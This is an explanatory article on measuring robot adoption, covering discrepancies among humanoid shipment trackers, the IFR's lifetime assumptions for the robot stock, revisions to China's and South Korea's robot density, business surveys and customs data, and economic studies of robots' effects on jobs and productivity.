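A company can receive an order, build the robot, ship it and see it start work in four different months, or across two different years. IDC estimated that cumulative orders had passed 35,000 when shipments were almost 18,000. A figure based on orders would be five times the IFR's. Interact Analysis counts production, which includes robots still in the maker's warehouse.

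The label can also be misleading. Counterpoint calls its 16,000 "installations", but the figure appears to count shipments. Counterpoint gives AgiBot a share of nearly 32%, which is about what you get by dividing the roughly 5,000 robots that left AgiBot's factory by 16,000.

These differences don't fully explain the disagreement. The firms' estimates for AgiBot are close, at 5,000 to 5,200 robots, probably because they all rely on the company for the figure. For Unitree, Omdia estimates 4,200 and Counterpoint's 27% share works out at about 4,300, well below the 5,500 that Unitree announced later in January 2026. The firms disagree most about the other makers, which account for about 3,600 robots in Omdia's total and about 9,000 in Interact Analysis's. Dozens of young companies, many of them Chinese and with few public accounts, are hard to survey, and no one has a trade association's returns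 to check the estimates against.

Tesla raises the same problem as Amazon. Counterpoint's figures include Tesla's Optimus robots, but these were not on general sale in 2025, and the IFR wants makers to report robots working at a customer's site.

### Humanoids in 2026

The trackers also disagree about 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 of them and Unitree more than 7,000. Entertainment, research and data production still accounted for more than 60% of shipments, compared with 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehousing and logistics.

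Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments for the full year, while Reuters quotes a Bank of America estimate of 90,000. If Counterpoint's first-half count is right, reaching 90,000 would take about 68,000 shipments in the second half, three times as many as in the first.

The IFR's number for 2026 should appear in autumn 2027 and will probably be far lower than either figure. In 2025 the IFR counted about 44% as many humanoids as Counterpoint did. At that ratio, 50,000 shipments by Counterpoint's count would be roughly 22,000 by the IFR's, and fewer if small entertainment robots keep gaining share. Two forecasters who agree about the industry could therefore differ by more than 25,000 robots if one is predicting the IFR's count and the other Counterpoint's.

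## How are the working stock and robot density calculated?

The IFR estimates that there were 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories at the end of 2025. No one counts them, and the estimate depends heavily on how long the IFR assumes robots last. Robot density is calculated from this estimate and from employment figures, which can change drastically. In April 2026, the IFR cut its density figure for China by about 70% because of new employment data.

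### The twelve-year rule

Outside Japan, the IFR counts each robot in the stock for twelve years and then removes it. The stock at the end of 2025 is therefore the sum of installations from 2014 to 2025. Japan's robot association calculates that country's stock itself, and its figure for 2024 was 450,530 robots, about a tenth of the world total. Müller says that observing the actual stock will not be feasible for the foreseeable future, so the IFR will keep the twelve-year rule.

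Anyone can repeat the sum from published figures. For 2014 to 2021, the table adds up Müller's installation figures for Asia, Europe and the Americas. The figures for 2011 to 2013 come from the IFR's (2017) press slides.

| Year | Robots installed (thousands) | Sum from that year to 2025 (thousands) | Lifetime this sum assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 600 | 600 | 1 year |
| 2024 | 542 | 1,142 | 2 years |
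| 2023 | 541 | 1,683 | 3 years |
| 2022 | 553 | 2,236 | 4 years |
| 2021 | 519 | 2,755 | 5 years |
| 2020 | 379 | 3,134 | 6 years |
| 2019 | 376 | 3,510 | 7 years |
| 2018 | 415 | 3,925 | 8 years |
| 2017 | 393 | 4,318 | 9 years |
| 2016 | 297 | 4,615 | 10 years |
| 2015 | 249 | 4,864 | 11 years |
| 2014 | 213 | 5,077 | 12 years |
| 2013 | 178 | 5,255 | 13 years |
| 2012 | 159 | 5,414 | 14 years |
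| 2011 | 166 | 5,580 | 15 years |

Twelve years of installations add up to 5.08 million, in line with the 2024 stock of 4,663,698 plus the IFR's 9% growth. The same sum for 2024 is 4.66 million, also in line with the published figure. Both sums are slightly low because the three regions leave out Africa and robots with no known destination, which together made up 5,000 to 12,000 robots a year from 2022 to 2024.

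The table also shows how much the estimated stock depends on the assumed lifetime. If robots lasted eight years, about 3.9 million would be in use, 23% fewer than the IFR reports. If they lasted five years, the stock would be under 2.8 million, or 46% fewer. If they lasted fifteen years, it would be about 5.6 million, only 10% more than the IFR reports.

Changing the assumed lifetime has a lopsided effect because the market has grown so much. A longer lifetime adds robots from 2011 to 2013, when factories bought fewer than 180,000 a year, while a shorter one removes robots from years when they bought two or three times as many. If the twelve-year assumption is wrong, the estimated stock could be far too high but is probably not far too low.

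### How long do robots last?

The main evidence that robots have a long service life is a pilot study that the IFR and the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe carried out in 2000 with major robot manufacturers. According to Müller, it indicated that twelve years might be a conservative estimate and that the average could be closer to fifteen.

The study is more than 25 years old and covered robots from the 1980s and 1990s, when the typical customer was a car plant with a maintenance crew. It also relied on manufacturers, who know when they ship a robot but may not hear when a customer scraps it. It is reasonable evidence for large welding and handling arms, but weak evidence for the small, cheap arms that make up a growing part of the market.

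Tax rules suggest a much shorter service life. German tax tables write off robots over five years in the car industry and six in mechanical engineering, and US tax law also uses five years. Müller thinks these periods probably understate real service life, since owners can refurbish their robots. He is surely right that they are poor evidence, because tax periods set how quickly a company may deduct a robot's cost from its profits, and a company has no reason to scrap a working robot once it has deducted the full cost.

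The best argument for a lower figure is the IFR's own remark about low-cost robots, which Müller expects to last less than five years. He gives no measurements and doesn't say how many robots are low-cost, but the effect could be substantial. If a third of the robots installed each year lasted five years and the rest twelve, the stock in 2025 would be 4.3 million, 15% below the total under the IFR's rule. If the other two thirds lasted fifteen years, as the pilot study suggested, the stock would be 4.6 million.

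A range of 4 to 5.5 million therefore seems fair for 2025, and the IFR's number is in the upper half of it. If low-cost robots keep gaining share, the rule will overstate growth as well as the level, because it will still include machines that owners have already thrown away.

The rule also does not account for what happens to individual robots. If a plant closes seven years after installing a robot, the robot stays in the stock for another five years, whether the owner sells, stores or scraps it. If a dealer refurbishes it and sells it abroad, it still counts in the first country's stock. The IFR's headline figure is therefore the number of robots that would be operating if the assumption held.

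### Constant yearly depreciation

Economists usually treat equipment differently. They assume that a fixed share of the stock wears out or loses its value each year, a method they call perpetual inventory:

stock this year = (1 − d) × stock last year + installations this year

Here d is the yearly depreciation rate. Each robot counts for a little less every year, rather than dropping out of the stock on a set date. After twelve years, a robot counts for 54% of a new one at a rate of 5%, and 28% at a rate of 10%.

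Jurkat and colleagues turned this equation around to find the rate hidden in the IFR's own figures:

d = 1 − (stock this year − installations this year) ÷ stock last year

For the world stock between 1993 and 2019, the implied rate averaged 7% a year, ranging from 4.6% to 9.8%. The average across individual countries was only 4%, probably because many countries started buying robots late. If a country's oldest robot is ten years old, the IFR's rule retires nothing, so the implied rate is zero.

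The same formula works for 2024. The world stock at the end of 2023 was 4,281,585, according to the IFR's *Record of 4 Million Robots in Factories Worldwide* (2024). Factories installed 542,076 robots in 2024 and the stock rose to 4,663,698, so about 160,000 robots, or 3.7%, dropped out of the count. That is a lower rate than in any year Jurkat and colleagues examined. It is low because the robots that dropped out dated from 2012, when the market was less than a third of its present size, not because robots have become more durable. If installations stayed constant for twelve years, one robot in twelve, or 8.3%, would drop out each year under the same rule.

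The rates and lifetimes give these results for 2025. The depreciation rows start from the IFR's 2013 stock of 1,332,000 robots, from the slides for its *Press Conference 2024* (2024).

| Assumption | Stock at end of 2025 | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year life | 2.8 million | +7% | +9% |
| 8-year life | 3.9 million | +7% | +6% |
| 12-year life (IFR) | 5.1 million | +9% | +9% |
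| 15-year life | 5.6 million | +10% | +9% |
| 5% depreciation a year | 4.8 million | +8% | +9% |
| 7% depreciation a year | 4.3 million | +8% | +8% |
| 10% depreciation a year | 3.7 million | +7% | +7% |
| 15% depreciation a year | 3.0 million | +6% | +7% |

Jurkat and colleagues compared depreciation rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, all of which economists have used, and found that 5% came closest to the IFR's stock. By 2025, even the 5% rate gives about 280,000 fewer robots than the twelve-year rule.

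Neither method describes real robots well. Factories probably scrap few robots in the first years and more later, but a constant depreciation rate removes the same share of new and old robots, and the IFR's rule removes none until they are twelve years old. The IFR's rule looks like the better approximation of the number of robots physically in place. Constant depreciation suits a study of how much productive equipment a country has, because an old robot is usually worth less to its owner than a new one even when both still run.

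The IFR counts every robot as one unit, whatever its quality. Jurkat and colleagues point out that if robots have improved, a stock adjusted for quality would have grown faster than the published one. Changing the assumed robot lifetime cannot correct for this.

### Why the stock hides changes in demand

The stock grew 9% in 2024, although installations rose only 0.1%. Annual installations stayed between about 520,000 and 553,000 from 2021 to 2024, but the stock grew 34% between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024. It grew because the calculation added recent years with many installations and dropped earlier years with fewer. In 2024 it added 542,000 new robots and dropped the 159,000 installed in 2012, a net gain of 383,000.

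Installations then rose 11% in 2025, and the stock again grew 9%. Stock growth alone therefore did not distinguish a stagnant year for installations from a strong one.

Installations would have had to fall by two thirds in 2025 for the stock to shrink, because only the 178,000 robots installed in 2013 were due for retirement that year. If factories had kept installing 542,000 robots a year after 2024, the stock would have risen until 2033 and reached about 6.5 million, roughly 40% above its 2024 level.

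Past recessions and booms also affect stock growth twelve years later, when the robots installed then leave the stock. The stock grew 15% in 2021, partly because the robots leaving it dated from 2009, when the financial crisis had cut world installations to 60,000. Around 2029, retirements will rise from about 297,000 to about 393,000 in a single year, because installations were much higher in 2017 than in 2016. Stock growth will then slow unless new installations make up the difference.

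The stock is easy to forecast a year ahead because most of it is already installed. The IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026, and about 213,000 robots from 2014 will drop out of the count, so the stock should reach roughly 5.5 million. If installations were 10% lower than expected, the stock would miss that figure by only about 1%, so an accurate one-year forecast of the stock shows very little skill.

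The stock is more useful for judging what new software could do with existing machines. Under the IFR's rule, 54% of the robots in use at the end of 2025 were installed in 2021 or later, and 23% were installed from 2014 to 2017. If the total includes robots that no longer exist, most of them will be in the older group, which is probably the hardest to upgrade. Estimates of how many robots could run new AI models should therefore start with those installed since 2021, because their number depends much less on the assumed lifetime.

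### How the IFR revised China's density

Robot density has all the weaknesses of both the working stock and the employment figures. Müller warns that density changes more between editions than other data because employment figures arrive late. The IFR often has to use preliminary or estimated employment numbers and correct them later.

These are the figures as the IFR first published them and then revised them:

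| | 2023, published November 2024 | 2024, published September 2025 | 2024, published April 2026 | 2025, published November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 162 | 177 | 132 | 152 |
| Asia | 182 | 204 | 131 | 144 |
| China | 470 | 567 | 166 | 193 |
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 770 | 818 | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 419 | 446 | 446 | 452 |
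| United States | 295 | – | 307 | 323 |

The IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) put China's robot density at 470 for 2023, which ranked third in the world after overtaking Germany and Japan. In the *Foreword* to the next edition, Scheuter (2025), chair of the IFR's committee of industrial robot suppliers, gave a figure of 567 for 2024, still third. Seven months later, the IFR lowered the 2024 figure to 166, based on updated labour market data from China's National Bureau of Statistics, and ranked China 22nd in the world and sixth in Asia.

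China's stock was 2,027,190 robots in both cases, so the IFR must have divided by very different workforces. A density of 567 implies 36 million manufacturing employees, and a density of 166 implies 122 million. The 2023 density implies about 37 million, since China had roughly 1.75 million robots then. These estimates assume that the IFR counts the whole stock. If it leaves out robots used outside manufacturing, the workforces it used are a little smaller, but the ratio between them stays about the same.

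The IFR didn't explain in its April announcement why the earlier workforce figure was so small. The most likely explanation is that the old source covered only part of Chinese manufacturing, such as larger employers in cities. The IFR has also said that China would need robots in its rural regions as well as its manufacturing hubs to reach a high density, which fits this explanation.

The cut to China's figure also explains the fall in the world average from 177 to 132. Dividing the world stock by each average gives a global manufacturing workforce of about 264 million before the revision and 353 million after it, and China accounts for 86 million of the 90 million difference. For all other countries combined, density is about 115 robots per 10,000 employees both before and after the revision. The revision lowered China's density from five times that level to about one and a half times.

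The revision also overturned comparisons between continents. Müller's edition gave Asia 204 robots per 10,000 employees, Europe 148 and the Americas 131. The revision lowered Asia's figure to 131, the same as the Americas' figure in Müller's edition.

Demaitre (2026) collected industry reactions in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International welcomed what looked like better data and said people would have to rethink China's standing as a robot power on some measures. Jeff Burnstein, president of the North American trade group A3, expected China to move up the ranking quickly at its present pace.

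The newest figures support Burnstein so far. *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*, an article in the Spanish trade magazine Interempresas on the IFR's November 2026 release, puts China's robot density at 193 for 2025, 19th in the world. *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), from the electronics news site Evertiq, gives the same number and rank. According to Interempresas, the calculation uses employment data from China's National Economic Census. China had at most 2.38 million robots at the end of 2025, so the implied workforce is no more than about 123 million, which is consistent with the revised figure for 2024.

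The revision changed the growth rate of China's robot density much less than its level. Density rose by 21% between 2023 and 2024 on the old basis and by 17% on the new one. The IFR says it rose 147% between 2020 and 2025, or about 20% a year, which implies a 2020 density of only about 78. China's government has set targets for robot density, and such a revision would affect a growth target much less than a target for the level.

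The world average for robot density may still be revised. It rose 15%, from 132 for 2024 to 152 for 2025, while the world stock grew only 9%. Density rose 10% in Asia, 5% in North America and 4% in the European Union, so those regions can't account for the 15% rise. The IFR has probably revised employment figures elsewhere or changed which countries it includes. It called 152 a new peak, but it originally published an average of 162 for 2023, so 152 can be a peak only if the figures for earlier years have been revised.

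### Why did South Korea's density fall?

South Korea's density fell 13%, from 1,220 for 2024 to 1,066 for 2025. Density rose in every other country that can be compared across the two releases. The IFR's November release, as Interempresas reproduces it, calls South Korea the undisputed leader and does not explain the fall.

A shortage of new robots can't explain the 13% drop in South Korea's robot density. The country installed about 30,000 robots in 2025, only 1% fewer than the year before. For the stock alone to cause the drop, it would have had to shrink by about 49,000 robots. That means retiring about 79,000 robots installed in 2013, when factories worldwide installed only 178,000.

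The workforces implied by the published densities suggest that the 2024 density is out of line with those for 2023 and 2025. Scheuter gives South Korea 8.4% of the world stock, or about 392,000 robots, so the 2024 density of 1,220 implies 3.2 million manufacturing employees. Subtracting the 2024 installations from that stock and dividing by the 2023 density of 1,012 gives at least 3.6 million employees for 2023. Working forward to 2025 gives between 3.7 and 4 million. For all three densities to be right, South Korea would have had to lose at least a tenth of its factory workers in one year and hire even more the next.

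Such a swing is very unlikely. The IFR probably used a preliminary or incomplete employment figure for 2024 and replaced it in the following edition, the kind of correction Müller describes. If so, the earlier rise from 1,012 to 1,220 was also mostly an error, and the 2024 density on the new basis should be a little over 1,000. The revised 2024 figure in the IFR's 2026 edition would show whether this explanation is right.

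### What density can still show

Density is still the simplest way to compare countries of different sizes, if all the figures come from the same edition and the gaps are large. South Korea, at 1,066, clearly uses more robots per factory worker than Germany, at 469, and Germany clearly uses more than China, at 193. Germany's lead over Japan, which is at 452, is much smaller than the error that probably affected South Korea's figure, so the order of Germany and Japan means little.

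Robot density also gives a rough idea of how much room a market has to grow. On the new figures, China's 122 million factory workers would need about 5.7 million robots to match Germany's density, which is more than 3.3 million above the present stock. Installing the additional robots would take over nine years at the 2025 rate, not counting replacements for old ones. On the old figures, China had already overtaken Germany, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected Chinese demand to level off.

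Samantha Mou, an analyst at Interact Analysis, told Demaitre that markets with high density tend to grow slowly while those with low density grow faster. China used to be a clear exception, since it ranked third in density and was also the main source of growth. It now fits the pattern, but only because a corrected workforce figure lowered its density to 166. Chinese industries also may not all need as many robots per worker as German industry does.

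Robot density differs between countries partly because they make different things. The IFR attributes South Korea's lead to its large electronics and car industries, the two biggest buyers of robots. A country that mainly makes clothes will have a low density even if its factories are as modern as any other clothing factories. The IFR also calculates density for single industries, which allows fairer comparisons between countries.

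Density can also rise without any new robots. If a country's manufacturing employment falls by 10% and its robot stock stays the same, density rises by 11%. Closing a plant where workers assemble products by hand therefore raises density, even though no work has been automated.

For trends over several years, the safest method is to divide the IFR's stock by one employment series from a single source. This removes the jumps caused by the IFR's changes of employment data, but not the uncertainty about how long robots last.

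## What do company surveys, customs records and job studies add?

Robot density is an average, so it is the same whether a hundred factories own one robot each or one factory owns a hundred. To find out how robots are distributed, statistics offices ask companies whether they use robots and how much they spend on them. Economists combine these answers, or the IFR's counts, with employment records to estimate how robots affect jobs and productivity.

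### How many companies use robots?

The US Census Bureau asks about robots in several surveys. In the Annual Business Survey, firms in every industry report which technologies they use in production. In the Economic Census, factories report on industrial robots at each site. *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025), a Bureau publication, counts a plant as having robots if any are active there, or if it bought some or spent money on robotic equipment during the year. The Bureau released the 2022 plant figures in August 2025 and labels them experimental. Only 60% of plants responded. *The Robots Nobody Bought*, an essay on a robotics blog, compares the two surveys' results.

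Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks enterprises with at least ten employees whether they use industrial or service robots. Daily Sabah's *EU data 7 percent of enterprises used robots last year* (2019) reports the 2018 results. Eurofound's *Share of enterprises using industrial or service robots in the EU* shows Eurostat's series up to 2022, but the series has no 2018 data for Belgium, Ireland and three other countries.

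Germany's Institute for Employment Research surveys more than 16,000 workplaces a year. *Robots and Firm Investment* (Benmelech and Zator, 2023) shows how much the wording of the survey's question matters. In 2017 the institute asked about program-controlled equipment and gave industrial robots and CNC machines (computer-controlled lathes, mills and similar tools) as examples. In 2019 it asked how many robots each workplace had and told respondents to exclude CNC machines.

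| Survey | Who answered | Year | Share using robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Annual Business Survey | Firms in all industries | 2022 | 1.3% |
| US Annual Business Survey | Manufacturing firms | 2022 | 8.3% |
| US Economic Census | Manufacturing plants | 2022 | 6.4% |
| Eurostat | Enterprises with 10 or more employees | 2018 | 7% |
| German panel, robots or CNC machines | Workplaces in all industries | 2017 | about 15% |
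| German panel, robots only | Workplaces in all industries | 2019 | at most 5% |

Most of the German workplaces that said yes in 2017 must have had CNC machines and no robots, since German workplaces did not scrap two thirds of their robots between 2017 and 2019.

Eurostat's 7% and the American 1.3% aren't directly comparable. Eurostat leaves out enterprises with fewer than ten employees, while the American survey includes firms with a single employee. Very small firms rarely have robots, so including them lowers the American figure.

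Countries also rank differently by the share of companies that use robots than by robot density. In 2018 Spain led Eurostat's table at 11%, followed by Denmark and Finland at 10% and Italy at 9%. Germany ranked lower, although its factories have one of the highest robot densities in the world. Its robots belong to fewer owners, many of them large car plants. The share of users is more useful for forecasting whether robots will spread to new kinds of business, because density can keep rising when existing owners buy more.

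Spain's Survey on Business Strategies followed individual manufacturing firms for an unusually long period, from 1990 to 2017, so researchers can compare the same firm before and after it adopted robots. *Multinationals Robots and the Labor Share* (2024) uses the survey to argue that foreign takeovers and robots reinforce each other in reducing workers' share of income.

### Large plants and few industries

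In the United States, 1.6% of factories with five workers or fewer have robots, compared with 41% of those with at least 1,000. The 6.4% of factories that have robots employ about a quarter of all manufacturing workers. Eurostat found a similar pattern in 2018, when 5% of small enterprises, 12% of medium ones and 25% of those with at least 250 employees used robots.

Workers in the vehicle industry are more likely than other manufacturing workers to be at a plant with robots. Only 15% of American plants that make transport equipment have robots, but those plants employ 49% of the industry's workers. In Michigan, the centre of the US car industry, two in five manufacturing workers are at a plant with robots.

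In the German panel, a small number of very large users own most of the robots. Workplaces in the 2019 sample averaged more than one robot each, but at least 95% had none, so those with robots must have averaged more than 20. Even at the 99th percentile, a workplace had only four.

In the American survey, 71% of all firms and 55% of manufacturers called robots "not applicable" to their business. These firms include dental practices and law offices, but also workshops that make small batches of many different parts. The survey can't show whether robots are unable to do the workshops' work or would just cost too much to set up.

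*The Robots Nobody Bought* partly avoids this problem by looking only at firms that consider robots applicable. Among those with one to four employees, about 19% use robots, compared with 79% of those with 25,000 or more. For specialised software, the equivalent shares are 78% and 92%. The figures for the largest firms are imprecise because they come from a few hundred companies, but that imprecision is far too small to explain why use rises so much more with firm size for robots than for software.

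The essay puts the difference down to the cost of fitting a robot to a particular workplace, which includes building a fixture to hold the part, fencing off the area and programming the arm. A large plant can spread that cost over many more products than a small one. This agrees with the IFR's assumption that the robot accounts for only about a third of the price of a working system. If better AI made robots much easier to set up, more small plants should have them, but the IFR's national totals would not show this shift.

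### How much companies spend on robots

Benmelech and Zator estimated robots' share of investment in nine developed countries. Their data ended in 2016, so the method is now more useful than the exact numbers.

One estimate puts spending on robots at about €11 per worker per year. It multiplies the IFR's installations, about 0.24 new robots a year for every 1,000 workers in the whole economy, by an average price of €45,000, based on IFR estimates. Companies spent €848 per worker on computer and communications equipment and €1,722 on software and data. Tripling the robot figure to cover peripherals and installation gives about €33, or about 4% of spending on computer and communications equipment.

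As a check on their estimate, researchers matched the IFR's data with the accounts of almost 55,000 European manufacturers and measured how much more firms invested when their industry bought more robots. The estimate and the check both put robots at about 2% of investment in manufacturing and about 0.3% of equipment spending in the whole economy. In car making, the share was around 15%.

The US Census Bureau measures spending directly and gets a higher figure. Companies spent $7.5 billion on robotic equipment in 2019, or 0.7% of their equipment spending (*2019 Annual Capital Expenditures for Robotic Equipment*, 2021). The total was $9.9 billion, or 1.0%, in 2020 (Census Bureau, 2022) and almost $13 billion, or 1.1%, in 2022 (*U.S. Capital Expenditures in Robotic Equipment totaled $12,960 million in 2022*, 2024). The rise from 2021 to 2022 was not statistically significant.

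This is about four times Benmelech and Zator's share, mainly because the Census Bureau counts more kinds of machine. The Bureau's *Capital Expenditures for Robotic Equipment* explains that its spending survey covers service robots as well as industrial ones. According to Rinehart (2024), *ACES Robotics (Capitalized Expenditures for Robotic Equipment)*, the survey includes robots for cleaning, demolition and surgery but excludes cash machines, CNC machines and self-service kiosks. In the Economic Census, manufacturers reported spending $3.9 billion on robotic equipment in 2022. If the two surveys are comparable, most American spending on robots that year took place outside factories, in parts of the economy that the IFR's industrial figures barely cover.

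The spending series may end there. The Census Bureau has merged this survey and six others into one, and in April 2026 it published the first investment data from the new survey, for 2023. The description in the Census Bureau's *Capital Expenditures for the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2026) doesn't mention robots.

Benmelech and Zator also compared robot spending with early spending on computers. In 1995, robots, including installation and peripherals, made up a larger share of investment than computer equipment did in 1980. Computers' share then rose quickly and passed 1.5% of all investment by 2000, while robots' share in 2015 was still about a tenth of that level. They found that most of the growth in robot sales came from China and other countries catching up, while growth in Europe and North America was steady and moderate.

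Ten years later that description still fits. The IFR counted about 207,000 installations outside China in 2016 and a little under 250,000 in 2025, a rise of roughly a fifth. The comparison with computers is a weaker guide to the future, because it describes robots that need expensive programming for each job. If learned software removed much of that cost, there would be little reason to expect spending to follow its old path.

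### Customs records and orders

Customs offices record who imports robots, which lets researchers identify adopters without a survey. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* uses French records from 1994 to 2013 to compare importers with other firms in the same narrow industry. Firms tended to import robots after a period of growth, which makes it hard to tell whether the robots or the earlier growth caused later changes at those firms.

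Customs records miss robots that companies buy from domestic makers. If a factory buys a foreign arm through a local dealer or system integrator, that intermediary looks like the adopter and the factory appears to have no robots. The records can also miss specialized robots, because the international customs code has long had a heading for industrial robots "not elsewhere specified", and officials could file a robot built for one job, such as welding, under welding equipment. A new heading for handling robots took effect in 2022, so a series that follows only the old heading loses those machines from that year on.

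Orders give an earlier signal than installations. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3) publishes the number of robots that North American companies order each quarter. It counted about 31,000 in 2024, while the IFR counted 43,545 installations in the United States, Canada and Mexico. A3 counts only orders reported by its participating suppliers, which probably explains most of the difference.

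Orders also swing more than installations. A3's order total fell by about 30% in 2023, from roughly 44,000 to 31,000, while the IFR's count of installations in the United States fell by only about 5%. Factories were still installing robots ordered during the boom of 2021 and 2022. A fall in orders is therefore a useful warning that installations will weaken, but a poor guide to how much.

### Why is China's official output so much higher?

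China's National Bureau of Statistics reported that the country produced about 556,000 industrial robots in 2024. The IFR counted about 295,000 installations in China that year.

Output and installations would differ even if everyone counted perfectly. Output includes robots that Chinese factories export, robots that foreign companies such as ABB and FANUC build in China, and robots still in a warehouse at the end of the year. Installations include imported robots.

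Trade can't explain a gap this large, however. The IFR counted 542,076 installations worldwide in 2024, fewer than the number of robots China reported producing. By the IFR's count, at most 295,000 of China's robots could have gone into Chinese factories. The remaining 261,000 or more would exceed all the robots installed in the rest of the world, many of which came from Japanese and European makers.

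The two bodies must therefore be counting different things. The bureau's annual bulletin gives its total in "sets" without a definition. That total probably includes simpler or more specialised machines that the IFR would reject. Some robots may also appear twice, if a company buys an arm, builds it into a welding cell and reports the cell as its own output. The IFR misses some Chinese makers, but their output would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap.

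The two series also grew at different rates in 2024, with output up about 14% and installations up about 7%. Because the bureau publishes the output figure monthly, it is most useful as an early sign of whether China's robot industry is expanding. Using it as the number of robots entering Chinese factories overstates that number by nearly 90%.

### How economists turn robot counts into exposure

The IFR doesn't report which firms or towns have robots, so economists who rely on its data have to estimate how exposed each industry or area was to them.

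Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), studied 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, set out and reran their method, which works as follows:

1. Estimate the stock of robots in each industry and country from the IFR's deliveries, assuming constant yearly depreciation.
2. Divide the stock by the hours people worked in that industry, in millions.
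3. Calculate how much this ratio rose between 1993 and 2007.
4. Rank every combination of country and industry by that rise, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest.
5. Test whether productivity, prices, wages and hours grew faster in the higher-ranked industries.

An industry may buy robots because it is already growing, which would make the robots look more productive than they are. Graetz and Michaels therefore also predicted each industry's robot use from its share of "replaceable hours" in 1980, before robots were common. These were American working hours in jobs whose titles matched something the IFR says robots do, such as welding.

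In "Robots at Work", Graetz and Michaels concluded that without the growth in robots, average labour productivity in 2007 would have been 5.1% lower, which is about 0.36 percentage points of growth a year. They found no significant effect on total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of hours fell.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), compared local areas within the United States instead. They assumed that each industry's robots are spread across the country in the same way as its workers. Liu, Luo and Seamans (2023), in *Pain or Anxiety?*, apply the simplest form of this formula to Chinese prefectures:

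exposure of an area = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs in a base year) × (robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationwide)

Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted the change in an industry's robots for growth in its output, since a growing industry buys more of every kind of machine. Suppose an industry goes from 10 robots per 1,000 workers to 20 while its output grows 30%. Keeping pace with output would have taken three more robots, so the adjusted increase is seven.

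Suppose that car making added 70 robots per 1,000 workers on this measure and every other industry added one. An area where 10% of workers make cars would have an exposure of 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 1, or 7.9. An area where 1% make cars would have an exposure of about 1.7. The calculation doesn't include a count of the robots in either area.

Local conditions could affect both jobs and robot purchases, so "Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to predict exposure to robots in the United States. It estimated that between 1990 and 2007, each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. With about 60% of adults in work, 1,000 workers correspond to about 1,670 adults, and 0.2% of that is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot.

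Both methods also need a rule for robots whose industry the IFR doesn't know. Graetz and Michaels allocated them in proportion to the robots with a known industry. Antón, Fernández-Macías and Winter-Ebmer (2020), in *Does robotization affect job quality?*, used only the three closest years with known industries and got almost identical series. This suggests that the choice of years matters little, but both rules would be wrong in the same way if the unclassified robots went to different industries from the classified ones.

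### Do the results hold up?

Bekhtiar and colleagues argue that many of Graetz and Michaels's results depend on which industries are in the sample. Graetz and Michaels included construction, education, farming and other industries with almost no robots. Between 1993 and 2007, industries outside manufacturing and mining added an average of 0.03 robots per million hours, compared with 1.8 in manufacturing and mining. Ranking the industries hides this difference, because each step in rank counts the same whether it represents a tiny fraction of a robot or several robots.

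A rerun of the analysis covers only manufacturing and mining, with extra controls for trade and workforce age. The estimates use replaceable hours and give the difference in growth, in logarithms, between the top and bottom of the ranking. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Outcome | All 14 industries | Manufacturing and mining only |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour worked | +1.21* | +0.61* |
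| Output per unit of labour and capital combined | +0.91* | +0.72* |
| Prices | −0.88* | −0.50 |
| Hours worked | −0.68* | +0.62 |
| Average wages | +0.05 | −0.05* |

In Bekhtiar and colleagues' reanalysis of Graetz and Michaels's results, the effect on output per hour falls by half. The effect on hours worked changes sign, but the new estimate is too imprecise to show a gain in jobs. Using Graetz and Michaels's procedure for the whole economy, Bekhtiar and colleagues put the productivity gain at about 3.5% instead of 5.1%, and their preferred estimate is 4.4%.

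The sample could mislead about how robots affect hours worked. Over the period, hours fell by about 16% in manufacturing and mining and rose by about 2% in the other industries. Comparing the two groups makes robots appear to destroy jobs, even if manufacturing shrank for other reasons. Researchers would normally deal with this by allowing each industry its own trend, but they can't here because an industry's replaceable hours are the same in every country.

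Dropping the industries without robots also leaves out jobs that robots may create there indirectly. If robots make cars cheaper and people spend the savings in restaurants, the analysis misses the new restaurant jobs. Bekhtiar and colleagues accept that their estimates can't show the effect of robots on employment in the whole economy. Their criticism is strongest on productivity, where the gain remains but is probably smaller than Graetz and Michaels thought.

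Graetz and Michaels also proposed predicting robot use from how much reaching and handling each industry's work involved. In the smaller sample, this measure predicts fewer robots where it should predict more, so Bekhtiar and colleagues advise against using it. For 2010 to 2015, they found productivity effects of a similar size, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure of.

To test for other explanations, Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for imports from China and Mexico, offshoring, the decline of routine jobs and investment in computers, and concluded that the effect of robots was separate from all of these.

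*Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) applies Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to the years 2004 to 2016, using code that Restrepo shared to measure exposure to robots. Job losses appear early in that period, as in the earlier study, but fade to nothing around 2010 and then turn into gains. Over the whole period, the estimate rules out a fall of more than about 0.02 percentage points in the share of people in work for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, a tenth of the earlier figure. Applications for disability benefits fell in the more exposed areas, especially among workers aged 55 to 64.

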